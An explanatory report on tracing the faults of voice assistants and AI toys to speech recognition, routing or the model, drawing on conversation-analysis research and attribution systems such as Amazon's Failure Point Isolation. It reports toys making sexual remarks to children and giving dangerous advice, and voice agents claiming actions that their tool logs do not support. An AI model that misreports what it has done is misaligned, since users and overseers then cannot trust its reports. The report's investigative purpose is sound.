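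OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules on protecting minors. FoloToy did not respond to a request for comment, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* (2025), but later changed the toy after an internal safety audit that took less than two weeks. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that FoloToy also told PIRG it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters. Both companies' responses are compatible with the evidence. GPT-4o most likely composed the sexual material, and FoloToy sold a toy in which nothing reliably caught it. Kumma's answers varied between attempts, so estimating how often it would repeat them requires replaying the conversations many times.

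The bunny that Mortimer describes provides weaker evidence against a model. The campaign group Alliance 4 Children had an adult speak to it as a young child would, and it responded with sexual remarks, including a suggestion that the child could consent to being touched. The questions were reportedly innocent, so the replies did not match them. The model could have caused this mismatch, but an investigator would have to see the transcript before concluding that it did, particularly if the adult was imitating a child's voice.

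### When the input is wrong and the model accepts it

Sometimes the input is wrong, but a careful model would have flagged it. The failure is then shared, because either a correct input or a more careful model would have prevented the harm.

Miko 3 is a mild example. Murray and colleagues found that the robot sometimes transcribed "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for people aged 17 and over. When a researcher said "Hey Miko, dance", it explained how to perform a dance move in the game. The robot displays each prompt on its screen, so the researchers could see the mistake. The recogniser was clearly wrong, but the same thing happened when the user's age was set to five. In a toy set up for a five-year-old, the prompt "CS GO dance" is good reason to suspect an error, especially as it sounds so much like the wake word.

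My Baby Bunny may be a more serious example. Suppose its transcript did contain something about killing. A sudden statement about suicide would have been possible but surprising after a series of questions about where babies come from, so "I may have misheard you. Are you all right?" would have been a better reply than "I can't help with killing you".

One view is that the recogniser is at fault and the model is not, because the model had no access to the sound and responded sensibly to the words it received. An assistant that keeps asking people to confirm what they said soon becomes irritating, and many misheard requests are plausible, such as a temperature of 32 instead of 22. Warnings about possible recognition errors also did little to help the models that Jung and Choi tested. In a crisis, dismissing unexpected statements as noise could be dangerous, because a child who really does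 talk about dying needs help.

The other view is that recognition errors are so common that the model should be able to handle them. A pharmacist who fills an obviously impossible prescription is still at fault, even though a doctor wrote it. The model only has to notice that the request makes little sense and ask about it, even if it cannot work out the missing word. It can check what the child said and direct them to an adult in the same reply.

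The second view is more convincing when the conversation gives a clear sign of trouble, as it may have done with the bunny, and the first when the wrong words are as plausible as the right ones. But blaming "the model" is slightly misleading when the failure is shared, because a toymaker decides whether the model receives the recogniser's confidence score, whether its instructions tell it to ask again, and whether the toy has time to ask before it answers. If the toymaker gave the model a bare transcript and told it to treat any mention of death as an emergency, the model could do little to avoid the mistake.

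An investigator can record both the stage where the error began and any later stage that could reasonably have caught it, rather than choosing between them. For Morritt's question about the heartbeat, the investigator would record that the error began in the vandalised Wikipedia article and that Alexa had no effective check on what it was about to read aloud.

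## What the user says next: conversational repair as evidence

People usually react when an assistant says something strange, and their reaction may help show what went wrong. Someone who thinks the assistant misheard will probably repeat the words more clearly, while someone who thinks it heard correctly is more likely to object to the reply. Any recording that continues for a few seconds after the harmful reply will contain this evidence, even if the company never releases its logs.

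Conversation analysis, the close study of recordings of ordinary talk, offers a way to interpret these reactions. One of its basic observations is that each turn shows how the speaker understood the previous one. If Ann says "It's cold in here" and Ben closes the window, he took it as a request. If he says "It's eighteen degrees", he took it as a remark, and Ann can now correct him. Similarly, an assistant's reply is some evidence of how the system understood the request, and the user's next turn is some evidence of how the user understood the reply.

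### How people repair a conversation

Repair is how speakers deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, distinguish repairs by who carries them out. In self-repair, speakers fix their own words, as in "Play the red song, no, the blue one", while in other-repair somebody else fixes them. Self-repair is far more common. The paper calls this a "preference", a technical term that refers to how turns follow one another, not to what speakers want.

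Starting a repair is a separate step from completing it. A listener who asks "The what song?" has started one, and the first speaker completes it by saying "blue". Mark Dingemanse and colleagues (2015) studied listener-started repairs in twelve languages and found one about every 1.4 minutes on average. Listeners tended to use the most specific form they could. Unlike "What?", "Who?" shows that the listener caught everything except a name.

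Drew (1997), in *'Open' Class Repair Initiators in Response to Sequential Sources of Troubles*, connects questions like "What?" with turns that do not fit what came before. A listener can hear every word of an abrupt change of subject and still say "What?" because the words make no sense at that point. A user who says "What?" after the toy says "I can't help with killing you" has probably heard it correctly.

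The type of repair that matters most for assistants comes one turn later, after a response has revealed a misunderstanding. Conversation analysts call it third-position repair because the first speaker corrects the misunderstanding in the third turn. Schegloff described it in a 1992 paper, *Repair After Next Turn*. In one of his examples, a man asks which ones are closed and which are open. His colleague starts pointing out shelters, and the man explains that he meant the roads. The colleague had heard the question correctly but misunderstood what it was about. With an assistant, the user's request is the first turn, the harmful reply is the second and "No, I meant..." is the third.

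### Reading the repair

These distinctions suggest a rough diagnostic:

| What the user does next | What the user seems to think | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same words, louder or slower | It misheard me | The transcript |
| Rewords the request, or says "No, I meant..." | It heard me but took it the wrong way | The route, then the model's reading of the request |
| Says "I didn't say that" | It is answering words I never spoke | The transcript, including invented words and false wakes, then anything saved from earlier conversations |
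| Asks "Why would you say that?" | It should not have said that, whatever it heard | The model, its instructions and any retrieved text |
| Says "What?" | Something is wrong | Everything |

A made-up exchange between a girl and a talking toy shows how this works over several turns, and how the cause can change along the way:

1. The girl asks how to make her kite fly. Nothing has gone wrong yet, as far as anyone can tell.
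2. The toy says that only a grown-up should use a knife. "Knife" sounds a little like "kite", so the reply itself points to a mishearing.
3. The girl says "My kite!", slowly and loudly. She repeats one word instead of the whole question, so she has located the trouble as well as reacting to it. Her repeat also gives an investigator a second, clearer recording of the word.
4. The toy tells her to take the kite up on the roof, where there is more wind. It now has the right word, but the advice is dangerous.
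5. The girl asks why she would go on the roof. She is disputing the advice, and she no longer seems to think that the toy misheard her.
6. The toy apologises for misunderstanding her. This would be a fair account of the second line, but it is probably wrong about the fourth.

The recogniser caused the odd remark about knives, but the toy gave the advice about the roof after it had received the right word. An investigator who looked only at the first repair would blame the recogniser for both.

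The method is also limited because repair is an imperfect sign of error even in human conversation. Schegloff, in *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation*, points out that people make repairs where there is no independently identifiable error, and let real mistakes pass. Kendrick (2015), in *Other-initiated repair in English*, collected 227 cases in which a listener seemed to start a repair, and found that in a substantial proportion the listener was doing something else, sometimes not seriously. For example, a tester who says "You what?" to a toy may be expressing astonishment for the camera.

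### Repair in real homes

In human conversation, both sides can usually work out what went wrong. Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life*, studied what happens when one side is an Amazon Echo. They gave five households an Echo each for a month, along with a recorder that always kept the last minute of sound. When someone said "Alexa", the recorder saved that minute and recorded at least one more. They collected over six hours of audio containing 883 requests.

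In one recording, a mother says "Set us a family quiz". Alexa replies that it cannot find the answer to the question it heard. Her daughter tries "Set a family quiz", and her son adds "please". Both get similar replies. The father then says "family quiz", and finally "Enable family quiz", at which point Alexa offers to enable a quiz with a similar name.

The family's first attempts keep nearly the same wording, as if Alexa had missed a word. Porcheron and colleagues think it more likely that "set" was not a command for starting this kind of game. If so, an investigator relying on the diagnostic would have looked for the fault in the recogniser, when it was in the choice of intent. Alexa's replies also described an instruction as a question, which probably added to the confusion.

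Another recording contains better clues. After Alexa fails to start a game called Beat the Intro, the father proposes a cause by asking his family whether that is really the game's name. Alexa later asks whether they want "a station for b b intro", which is good evidence that it lost part of the title. An ordinary log would contain Alexa's question but probably not the father's, because he was speaking to his family, not the device.

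By contrast, *Alexa, You're Really Stupid* (Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues, 2022) used Alexa's own logs, which pair each recording with its transcript and reply but contain little of what family members said to each other. Nine German families who had never owned a voice assistant, with 17 adults and 11 children aged 6 to 11, used one for five weeks. The researchers transcribed the recordings by hand and compared their transcripts with Alexa's.

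In the third week, a boy and a girl tried to find out which animal is the most agile, or "gelenkigste". They made eight requests and then gave up. Five of them show how the cause can move around:

| Request | Adjective in Alexa's transcript | Subject of Alexa's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | "Giftigste" (most venomous) | A jellyfish |
| Second, slightly reworded | Correct | The smartest animal |
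| Fifth | "Längste" (longest) | The blue whale |
| Sixth, repeated more loudly | Correct | The smallest animals |
| Eighth | "Beliebteste" (most beloved) | Seahorses, which Alexa said it liked |

The loud repeat was a sensible response to the blue whale answer, and the recogniser got the adjective right the next time. But Alexa still gave the wrong answer, so the second error came from a later stage. The children just heard two wrong animals in a row. Mavrina and colleagues note that some exchanges make sense only with the transcript.

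Rewording was the most common repair in the study, well ahead of repetition and changes in articulation. Between the first and second parts of the study, repetition fell from 5.5 to 2.8 times per 100 requests among children and from 3.5 to 1.8 among adults. So a repeat may be weaker evidence from a new owner, who repeats by default, than from someone who has had the device for a month. Mavrina and colleagues found no significant difference between children and adults in their choice of repair, but with nine families they could easily have missed one.

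Alghamdi, Halvey and Nicol (2024), in *System and User Strategies to Repair Conversational Breakdowns of Spoken Dialogue Systems*, reviewed 36 papers and concluded that the system's response strongly influences which repair the user chooses. An assistant that says "Sorry, I didn't catch that" invites the user to repeat the request, whatever the real problem was. An investigator should therefore check what the assistant said just before the repair, because it may have prompted the user's choice.

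Habits also differ by language. In one of the reviewed studies, 55.3% of Italian speakers used a special keyword to recover from a problem, compared with 9.6% of Turkish speakers. Much of the research based on recordings of real use predates 2009 and concerns telephone systems, so the exact figures may not apply to a conversational toy.

Repeating is also one of the least successful strategies. Alghamdi and colleagues report that it often fails, as do changes of pitch or volume, and that exaggeratedly clear speech can make recognition worse. If a toy gets the same word wrong twice, the user's shouting may have caused the second error.

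### Does the next turn identify the stage?

The best test of the diagnostic would compare users' reactions with the true causes of many errors. Park, Li and colleagues (2020) come fairly close in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*. They worked on Alexa, where an automatic tool flagged requests that seemed to leave the user dissatisfied. Signs of dissatisfaction include interrupting the reply, giving up, rewording the request, and starting the next turn with "no" or "I said". Tools of this kind can also use signs from the system, such as a stock error message.

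Trained annotators then examined 1,000 flagged requests, 100 from each of ten subject areas, and looked for the cause:

| Cause | All ten areas | Chit-chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition error | 29.8% | 32% |
| Wrong interpretation of correctly recognised words | 14.3% | 3% |
| Right interpretation but an unsatisfactory response | 24.8% | 7% |
| Annotators could not tell | 31.1% | 58% |

Signs of dissatisfaction were therefore good for finding problems but did not identify a single stage as the cause. In the chit-chat column, which is the closest to a conversation with a talking toy, the annotators could not determine the cause in more than half the cases. They agreed with one another 71.3% of the time. Park and colleagues did not report the causes separately for repeats, rewordings and objections, so a particular type of repair may predict the cause better than dissatisfaction in general.

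They also used successful rewordings to label errors. One user asked about the weather at Mission Beach, and Alexa replied that there weren't any missions near Long Beach. The user then asked for the weather in San Diego and got it. The system can infer that the first request was about the weather too, and learn from this without human help. In a check of 1,000 labels produced this way, the new interpretation was better than the original in 399 cases and worse in 77. The rest were ties or impossible to judge.

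A successful rewording shows an investigator what the user wanted, but it is less useful for finding the cause of the original error. "What's the weather in San Diego?" replaces "Mission Beach" with a more common place name, so it could succeed because the recogniser transcribes that name more reliably or because the router identifies it as a city. In this case the transcript contained "Mission Beach", so the problem was the interpretation, which a recording of the two questions alone would not have shown.

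Users often cannot tell either. In the German study, a man asked Alexa about the WHO and got a definition of Browser Helper Objects (BHOs), a kind of computer program. He then spelled out the abbreviation, but as "World Human Organisation", so his own mistake caused some of the later trouble. Similarly, when a user says "I didn't say that", it is strong evidence of what they intended to say, but people do misspeak without noticing, and only the recording can show whether they did.

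People are not very reliable at reporting their own repairs either. Mavrina and colleagues asked participants how often they reworded a failed request, and the answers did not predict how often they actually did. The analysis covered only nine households, so it had little power to detect a relationship. But people may well consider a slightly reworded request a repeat, so an investigator who asks a witness "Did you say it again?" should also ask for the exact words.

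### When the user is a small child

Many users never start a repair. In the German families, about 11 episodes per 100 requests ended with the user giving up, and only about two ended in a successful repair. An investigator who searched the logs for objections would miss users who gave up without objecting.

Small children may be especially unlikely to object. An adult who asks what a word means expects a definition and notices when the reply is something else, but a three-year-old may have no firm expectation of what a toy should say and may treat an alarming reply as just another odd remark. Even a child who is upset may go to a parent instead of arguing with the toy, so the repair happens outside the conversation with the toy.

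In the 2026 University of Cambridge study of Gabbo, a talking soft toy, a child told the toy "I'm sad" and it gave an unsuitably cheerful reply. Some reports say the toy misheard the child and others say it misread the child's emotion, which are different faults. If the speech recogniser transcribed the remark as "I'm glad", a cheerful reply suited the transcript. If it correctly transcribed "I'm sad", the model either failed to respond to a plain statement of feeling or followed an instruction to keep the mood light.

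An adult in the same position might have said "No, I said I'm *sad*" or "That's not very kind", which would have given at least a hint about which explanation seemed more likely. If a child says nothing and carries on playing, either explanation is still possible. Checking the transcript would settle the matter in a few seconds. Without it, the exchange could be described as "misheard" or "misread", and anyone who uses one of these words in a report is making a judgement about the cause.

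Parents can supply part of the missing evidence. In another German family, a boy asked Alexa what he could do with his mother and sister. The recogniser transcribed his question correctly, but Alexa did not respond. A woman, presumably his mother, took over and tried several wordings until "events" followed by the name of their city worked. Her rewording shows what she thought he meant, but a parent may guess wrong. Parents also usually speak more clearly than the child did, so if the second attempt succeeds, either the new words or the new voice could be the reason.

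### When the assistant explains itself

When users object, the assistant often gives an explanation such as "Sorry, I misheard you". Like My Baby Bunny's apology to the BBC reporter, this is very weak evidence of the cause. In a cascade, the language model that writes the explanation receives only the transcript, so it cannot compare it with the audio.

A tester can check an assistant's explanations by asking a question, confirming that the transcript and the answer are both correct, and then complaining that the assistant got it wrong. If the assistant apologises for mishearing, its apologies are not evidence about whether it misheard. The tester should repeat this several times, because the wording of the replies will vary.

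Fixed messages can mislead in the same way. When Alexa misheard the man's first question about the WHO, it said that it didn't know anything about that. Several attempts later, it correctly transcribed a question about the organisation's member states but gave almost the same reply, so users couldn't tell from the message whether Alexa had misheard a question or failed to answer it.

Designers may also include apologies for their effect on the user. Alghamdi and colleagues classify them as a "social" strategy, alongside humour. Some studies found that apologies improved people's opinion of the system, and others found little benefit. In one experiment, participants thought a robot that ignored its own mistake and said "OK" seemed more intelligent than one that apologised. Adding an apology for its effect on users does not give the assistant a way to identify what went wrong.

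The message "I didn't catch that" deserves more weight if the developer can show that it plays only when the recogniser's confidence falls below a set level. In that case, the message is evidence that confidence was low at that moment.

An unrelated reply can be more informative than a polite admission of failure. Mavrina and colleagues cite Cho and Rader's research on Google Home, which found that the standard "I don't know how to help with that" gave users the fewest clues, while unrelated answers sometimes helped them work out the problem. The definition of Browser Helper Objects is a good example, since it shows almost exactly which letters the recogniser got wrong.

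### Questions the assistant asks first

An assistant can also start the repair itself by asking about a doubtful transcript before acting on it. A question such as "Did you say kite or knife?" may prevent the harm, and together with the user's answer it leaves a record of which word was in doubt and which was intended.

Peng and colleagues built a system that tries to find the cause of a recognition error before it asks. Small detectors attached to the recogniser look for three kinds of trouble:

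- The sound was poor, because of noise or a bad connection. The system asks the user to repeat the words, perhaps somewhere quieter.
- The sound was clear but the recogniser could not cope with the content, such as a rare name or an unfamiliar accent. The system asks what the user meant, or how to spell the word.
- The recogniser dropped some speech altogether. The system has to ask about something that is not in the transcript.

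On clear recordings of financial conference calls, the detectors caught 58% of the wrong words, compared with 24% for a confidence score that raised about as many false alarms. On accented English, the detectors caught 39% and the confidence score caught 13%.

Asking the user also recovered information that guessing could not. On noisy calls, three rounds of questions reduced the word error rate from 17.6% to 12.1%. A language model that tried to correct the transcript by itself, using the recogniser's list of candidate sentences, reduced it only to 17.1%, because the right words were often missing from the list.

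Clarifying questions do not always work. In one case, the user spelled out the slang word "dunzo" letter by letter, but the system still ended up with "Zoe". A language model graded 141 of the questions and judged about 60% of them effective. The worst tended to be about dropped words, presumably because it is hard for a system to ask about a word it missed.

The system's diagnosis is also an estimate, even though it comes from inside the recogniser. When noise had caused an error, the detector identified noise as the cause 69.4% of the time and classified the sound as clean 24.5% of the time. Misdiagnosed requests still gained about 60% as much from the questions as correctly diagnosed ones, because "Could you repeat that?" helps with most problems.

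The errors the detectors missed were more serious. In the test on noisy calls, 1,148 requests contained a recognition error, and the system flagged nothing in 304 of them. It therefore asked no questions about those requests and left their transcripts uncorrected. The recogniser may have misheard the user even if a log from such a system contains no clarifying question.

These results also come from simulated conversations, in which a language model played the user and a synthetic voice read out its answers. When Peng and colleagues made the simulated users impatient and vague, the quality of the final replies hardly changed. About a third of the improvement disappeared when the synthetic voice imitated the original speaker's Indian accent instead of using a standard one. A small child would be a harder test, because the child might answer "Did you say kite or knife?" with "Yes!"

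## Error taxonomies and automatic attribution

A user's reaction is evidence about one conversation. A company that handles millions of requests a day also needs a fixed set of error categories, called an error taxonomy, and software that can assign errors to them without a person listening to every recording. Some taxonomies describe the surface error, such as an assistant ignoring a question or contradicting itself, while others identify the stage where it arose, such as the recogniser or the router. Anyone who can read the conversation can classify the surface error, but finding the stage usually takes the recording or the logs.

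### Naming what went wrong

*Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues, 2021) presents a surface taxonomy of 17 types of chatbot error, grouped by how much of the conversation a reader needs to see to notice them. A reader can notice a "grammatical error" from one sentence, but needs the user's previous turn to notice "ignore question", as when someone asks a chatbot what it eats and it replies that it likes sports. Noticing "self-contradiction" requires more of the conversation. "Lack of sociality" covers offensive remarks, and "lack of common sense" covers statements such as "Heat stroke is good, isn't it?"

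Higashinaka and colleagues tested the categories by having two experts and ten crowd workers label 599 inappropriate chatbot replies, all in Japanese. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which works for more than two people, and found 0.567 for the experts and 0.488 for the crowd workers. This is only moderate agreement, but with an earlier taxonomy based on theories of human conversation, agreement on the same replies was only 0.186 and 0.206.

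Another earlier taxonomy included the category "analysis failure", which comes close to naming a cause. Higashinaka and colleagues dropped it and two other categories from the comparison because they were ambiguous or depended on the annotator's understanding of dialogue systems. People can agree fairly well that a chatbot ignored a question, but the text of a conversation gives them little basis to agree on why.

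My Baby Bunny's reply to "What does sexual mean?" would fit at least two of the 17 types, because it ignored a question and changed the subject without explanation. Both labels would be correct whether the toy misheard the reporter, triggered the wrong script or ran a model that composed the whole message.

### Attention, hearing, meaning and joint action

The psychologist Herbert Clark described conversation in a way that comes closer to locating an error. In his account, a speaker and a listener have to succeed at four levels:

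1. Attention: the listener notices that the speaker is addressing them.
2. Hearing: the listener identifies the words.
3. Meaning: the listener recognises what the speaker means by them.
4. Joint action: the listener takes up what the speaker proposes, for example by answering a question.

Paek (2003), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Communication Errors*, uses these levels to classify errors from several fields. Each level depends on those below it, so a listener who misses the words cannot properly recognise the meaning. Clark called this "upward causality". Success at a higher level is therefore evidence of success at the lower ones, which he called "downward evidence". Four levels that can each be secure or in doubt give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but only five make sense between people: no doubt, or doubt at the top one, two, three or four levels.

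The levels correspond roughly to an assistant's wake detection, recogniser, choice of intent and reply. The Alilo rabbit's correct definition of "kink" is downward evidence that it recognised the word. An unsuitable reply, however, shows only that something failed at the top level or below it.

Paek warns that when an assistant is built from separate components, trouble in one does not always spread to the others. In the Telugu benchmark VākQA, for example, the recogniser's transcript sometimes led to a better answer than the correct text did. Paek also describes non-native speakers who appear to have followed everything because they give the expected response without having understood. Language models produce expected responses very easily, so a bland, suitable reply is weaker evidence of good hearing when it comes from a toy than when it comes from a person. A specific reply, like the rabbit's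 definition, is better evidence.

### Non-understanding and misunderstanding

*Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) distinguishes non-understandings, in which the system gets no interpretation of what the user said, from misunderstandings, in which it gets a wrong one. The distinction matters a great deal for harm because a system can always detect a non-understanding and ask the user to try again, but it processes a misunderstanding like any other request.

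Researchers studied 46 people using a telephone system for booking conference rooms and sorted the system's errors by Clark's levels. Some recordings were cut off or empty, some words were misrecognised, some requests used wording the system could not parse, and some asked for functions it did not have. Speech recognition caused 62% of non-understandings and 77% of misunderstandings. Those shares are probably too high for a current assistant, because the recogniser had a word error rate of 25.6% and the system accepted only a narrow range of phrasings.

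Bohus and Rudnicky also estimated how much each kind of error reduced the chance of a successful booking:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(5.28 − 7.41N − 16.62M))

N is the share of the user's turns that the system did not understand, and M is the share that it misunderstood. With N at 0.3 and M at 0, the formula gives a 96% chance of success. With the two values swapped, it gives 57%. By this estimate, a misunderstanding is 2.24 times as damaging to success as a non-understanding.

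A designer can turn some misunderstandings into non-understandings by making the system reject requests with low confidence scores. When the booking system did this, non-understandings rose from 10.1% to 17.2% of turns, and about 40% of the rejected requests had been understood correctly. That is annoying for someone booking a room, but in a toy for three-year-olds, asking a child to repeat a few questions unnecessarily would be much better than giving a frightening answer.

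Older parsers failed on garbled sentences, but a language model can answer almost any text. Unless the designer adds a check, many requests that would once have produced "Sorry, I didn't catch that" probably now produce a fluent reply to something the user never said.

### From a symptom to the stages behind it

Most surface symptoms have several possible sources:

| What the listener notices | Stages that could have caused it |
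|---|---|
| It speaks when nobody addressed it | Wake detection, a timeout that prompts a reply, the recogniser (invented words) |
| It says it did not understand | Recogniser, choice of intent, a confidence threshold set too high |
| It answers a different question | Recogniser, routing, text saved from earlier turns, generative model |
| It picks the wrong song, contact or device | Recogniser, matching of names to a catalogue, generative model (if it chooses the tool's settings) |
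| It gives false or dangerous advice on the right subject | Retrieved text, instructions, generative model |
| It makes a sexual or abusive remark unprompted | Recogniser (invented words), earlier speech by someone else, instructions, generative model |
| It gives a crisis message in reply to a harmless question | Recogniser, routing, safety filter, generative model |
| It claims to have done something it has not done | Generative model, a tool that reported success wrongly |
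| Its quality or tone changes suddenly | Routing between models, server fault, changed instructions |
| It makes strange noises or repeats syllables | Generative model, speech output |

Comparing the symptom with a record from inside the system can narrow the list of possible causes. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on simulated phone calls, compares what an agent tells the caller with its tool log. In 27 documented cases, the agent confidently announced an action or a state of affairs that the log did not support. Fourteen of these claims had no supporting tool evidence at all and four contradicted a tool's result, a difference the caller could not have heard. In the four contradictions, the tool had returned the correct result, so the agent is the likely source of the error.

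Symptoms can also appear well after the error that caused them. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which disturbs different parts of tool-using agents, found the most cascading errors when it disturbed the environment in which the tools run. Failures there appear late in the chain and can expose a wrong tool or setting chosen several steps earlier. In such cases, someone who sorted failures by the final error message would blame the wrong step.

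Even a failure that occurs only in speech may come from something other than a transcription error. *τ-Voice* (2026) examined tasks that agents completed in text but failed by voice. With clean audio, faulty reasoning was the most common cause, accounting for 13 of 43 failures. Among tasks that agents failed only after the testers added noise, accents and interruptions, reasoning and transcription errors each accounted for 16 of 48 failures.

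### An early count of harmful answers

In 2018, before assistants ran on language models, Timothy Bickmore and colleagues asked 54 people to put medical questions to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant and report what they would do with the answers. The participants completed only 168 of 394 tasks. In 49 of those 168 (29%), the action they reported could have harmed a patient, and in 27 it could have caused death.

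The study attributed these outcomes to both users and assistants. Some participants left out an important detail, such as a second medicine. Assistants misrecognised words or used only part of a long question, and some answers were incomplete. Participants could also draw the wrong conclusion from the information they received. The 29% figure is therefore not an error rate for any one component, and it is mainly of historical interest because today's products are so different.

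The assistant's logs also don't record whether a user misunderstood an answer. A patient could take a dangerous dose even if the assistant transcribed, routed and answered the question correctly. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes testing the whole path from speech recognition to what the patient understands and does. Under this proposal, good average performance could not make up for a critical failure, such as missing a warning sign after surgery. Hussein describes the framework as untested.

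### Amazon's Failure Point Isolation

The most detailed published system for automatic attribution in a voice assistant comes from Amazon. Khaziev, Shahid and colleagues (2022), in *FPI*, describe Failure Point Isolation, a model that predicts which component of an assistant caused a request to fail. It chooses between "correct" and five classes of error:

- False wake: the device was wrong to start listening.
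- Recognition error: the transcript was wrong.
- Language-understanding error: the system chose the wrong domain or intent.
- Entity error: it failed to identify a name in the request or matched it to the wrong song, contact or device.
- Result error: every earlier stage succeeded, but the system took the wrong action.

Several stages often fail in the same request, so the annotators attributed the error to the first stage that failed. In one example, a user says "Open the garage door", the transcript reads "garbage door", and the assistant says it cannot find a door with that name. The search for the door also failed, but the label is "recognition error". An early mistake counts only if it causes the request to fail. When the user repeats the request, the transcript omits "the" but the door opens, so the label is "correct".

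The rule gives each failure one label and directs attention to the earliest repair, but it can hide later failures. If a toy wakes by accident, mishears a conversation and then says something vicious, the rule attributes the whole failure to the false wake. If My Baby Bunny's transcript contained something about killing, the rule would label the failure a "recognition error", even if the toy should have checked before responding as it did.

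Annotators labelled about 11.5 million real requests in eight languages, and Khaziev and colleagues used most of them to train the model. The model receives the text of the user's request and the assistant's reply for the previous, current and next turns, so it can use any repair as a clue. It also receives log data: confidence scores, the chosen intent, the time between turns and the name of the subsystem that answered.

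For the test, Khaziev and colleagues assembled about 58,000 sessions with more reliable labels. Annotators and a group of models labelled each request separately, and a highly trained annotator settled any disagreement. The score for each class is its F1, which combines two measures:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all real cases

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

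F1 is high only if both are high. A model that labelled every request a recognition error would have perfect recall for that class but terrible precision. The average F1 gives equal weight to all six classes, however rare they are:

| Information and training | Average F1 | False wakes | Recognition errors | Result errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the current request only | 21.4% | 7.8% | 21.6% | 7.2% |
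| Assistant's reply added | 33.1% | 5.8% | 31.2% | 41.3% |
| Previous and next turns added | 40.3% | 16.1% | 40.3% | 48.4% |
| Logs from all components added | 51.4% | 39.7% | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| Improved training and design | 53.5% | 40.9% | 55.1% | 57.8% |

The logs were especially important for false wakes, where adding only the wake detector's data raised the score from 16.1% to 33.3%. The third row corresponds to an outside investigator who has a written conversation but no logs.

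The averages also look better than they should because they include "correct", by far the easiest class, on which the final model scored 94.1%. The average over the five kinds of error alone rises from 8.2% to 45.3%.

### What "92.2% of human performance" means

Khaziev and colleagues report that their system reaches 92.2% of human performance. They calculated this figure by dividing the model's F1 by that of single, non-expert annotators for each of six classes, then averaging the ratios. The annotators' F1 averaged 57.4% against the final labels, so the figure does not mean that the system finds the right stage 92.2% of the time. The model reached only 71.2% of the human score on false wakes but scored slightly higher than the annotators on result errors and correct requests.

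The human score is low because the task is hard. An annotator may have to search a music catalogue to recognise an entity error, for example. Khaziev and colleagues also point out that the failure point can be ambiguous unless someone reruns the request and corrects each component in turn. The careful labels used to score both the model and the annotators are therefore expert judgements, not proven causes.

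A response labelled "correct" can still be harmful, because the system checks whether the assistant delivered the response it was designed to deliver. If someone says "Make me a sandwich" and the assistant answers that it doesn't know how, the label is "correct". Alexa may also have worked as designed when it read out the vandalised Wikipedia passage about heartbeats. In a modern toy, the "result" class would also combine faults as different as a bad instruction, a malfunctioning filter and a model that composed something cruel. A developer would need to divide that class before using it to study model misbehaviour.

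### Finer labels and fewer mistakes

A later Amazon project shows how much work it takes to divide just one class. MacLaughlin, Rumshisky and colleagues, in *Self-Healing Through Error Detection, Attribution, and Retraining*, wanted to find errors by the domain classifiers, which sort requests by subject. The original "language-understanding" label was too coarse, because an intent model or a handwritten rule could also have caused the error. They therefore built a three-step process:

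1. A separate model finds interactions that probably left the user dissatisfied.
2. Filters remove requests that a fixed rule handled, since retraining a classifier would not change those.
3. A new version of Failure Point Isolation decides whether the domain classifier was to blame.

The new version had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.59, for an F1 of 0.64. When MacLaughlin and colleagues accepted only predictions with a confidence above 0.9, precision rose to about 0.85, but recall fell to about 0.16. Out of 1,000 real classifier errors, the stricter setting would find about 160 and miss about 840. It would also wrongly flag about 28 other requests.

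That trade suited the researchers' purpose because Amazon has so much traffic that even 16% of the errors makes a useful training set, and wrong examples can damage a model. Adding the flagged requests to the training data improved the classifiers in six of nine domains. When the researchers skipped attribution and chose requests based only on user dissatisfaction, the classifiers got worse in most domains. Attribution was weak in the three domains that did not benefit from the full method, with F1 scores between 0.31 and 0.42.

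The same setting is much less useful for investigating a particular reply. A flag would be a strong lead, but an investigator could conclude almost nothing from its absence.

In another follow-up, *Significant ASR Error Detection for Conversational Voice Assistants*, Harvill, Khaziev and colleagues tested the original system, Failure Point Isolation, on recognition errors that change the meaning of a request. They count it as a serious error when a request for the song "The Way I Tend to Be" is transcribed as "play the way i tender he", but not when "turn all kitchen lights off" becomes "turn off kitchen lights off". Failure Point Isolation found 33% of the serious errors. A language model that compared the assistant's transcript with a correct one found 80%, with about the same precision.

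The comparison is a little unfair to the older system, which was trained to explain failed interactions rather than judge transcripts, and which had no correct transcript to work from. The practical lesson from that difference is that a few seconds of saved audio, which a person or a better recogniser can transcribe again, may be more useful than dozens of indirect clues from the logs.

The kind of word misheard also helps predict whether a recognition error will do damage. In their test of misheard words and tool calls, Wang and colleagues ranked a damaging error above a harmless one 78% of the time when they used detailed labels such as "number" or "negation", compared with 73% when they simply divided words into critical and non-critical.

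### Language models as attributors

Failure Point Isolation needed millions of labelled examples. A general-purpose language model can identify the faulty step in a log without special training, which makes attribution affordable for a small toymaker. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known test of this, Who&When. It contains failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together on tasks such as answering a difficult question by searching the web.

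Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failed run into a success. They attribute the failure to the earliest decisive mistake. This resembles Amazon's rule, but makes explicit that an early mistake is not the cause if correcting it would not have made the run succeed.

Three experts spent about 84 hours applying this definition to the logs, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then had language models do the same job by reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until they found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On the longer logs from a hand-built system, the best accuracy for identifying the step was 8.77%.

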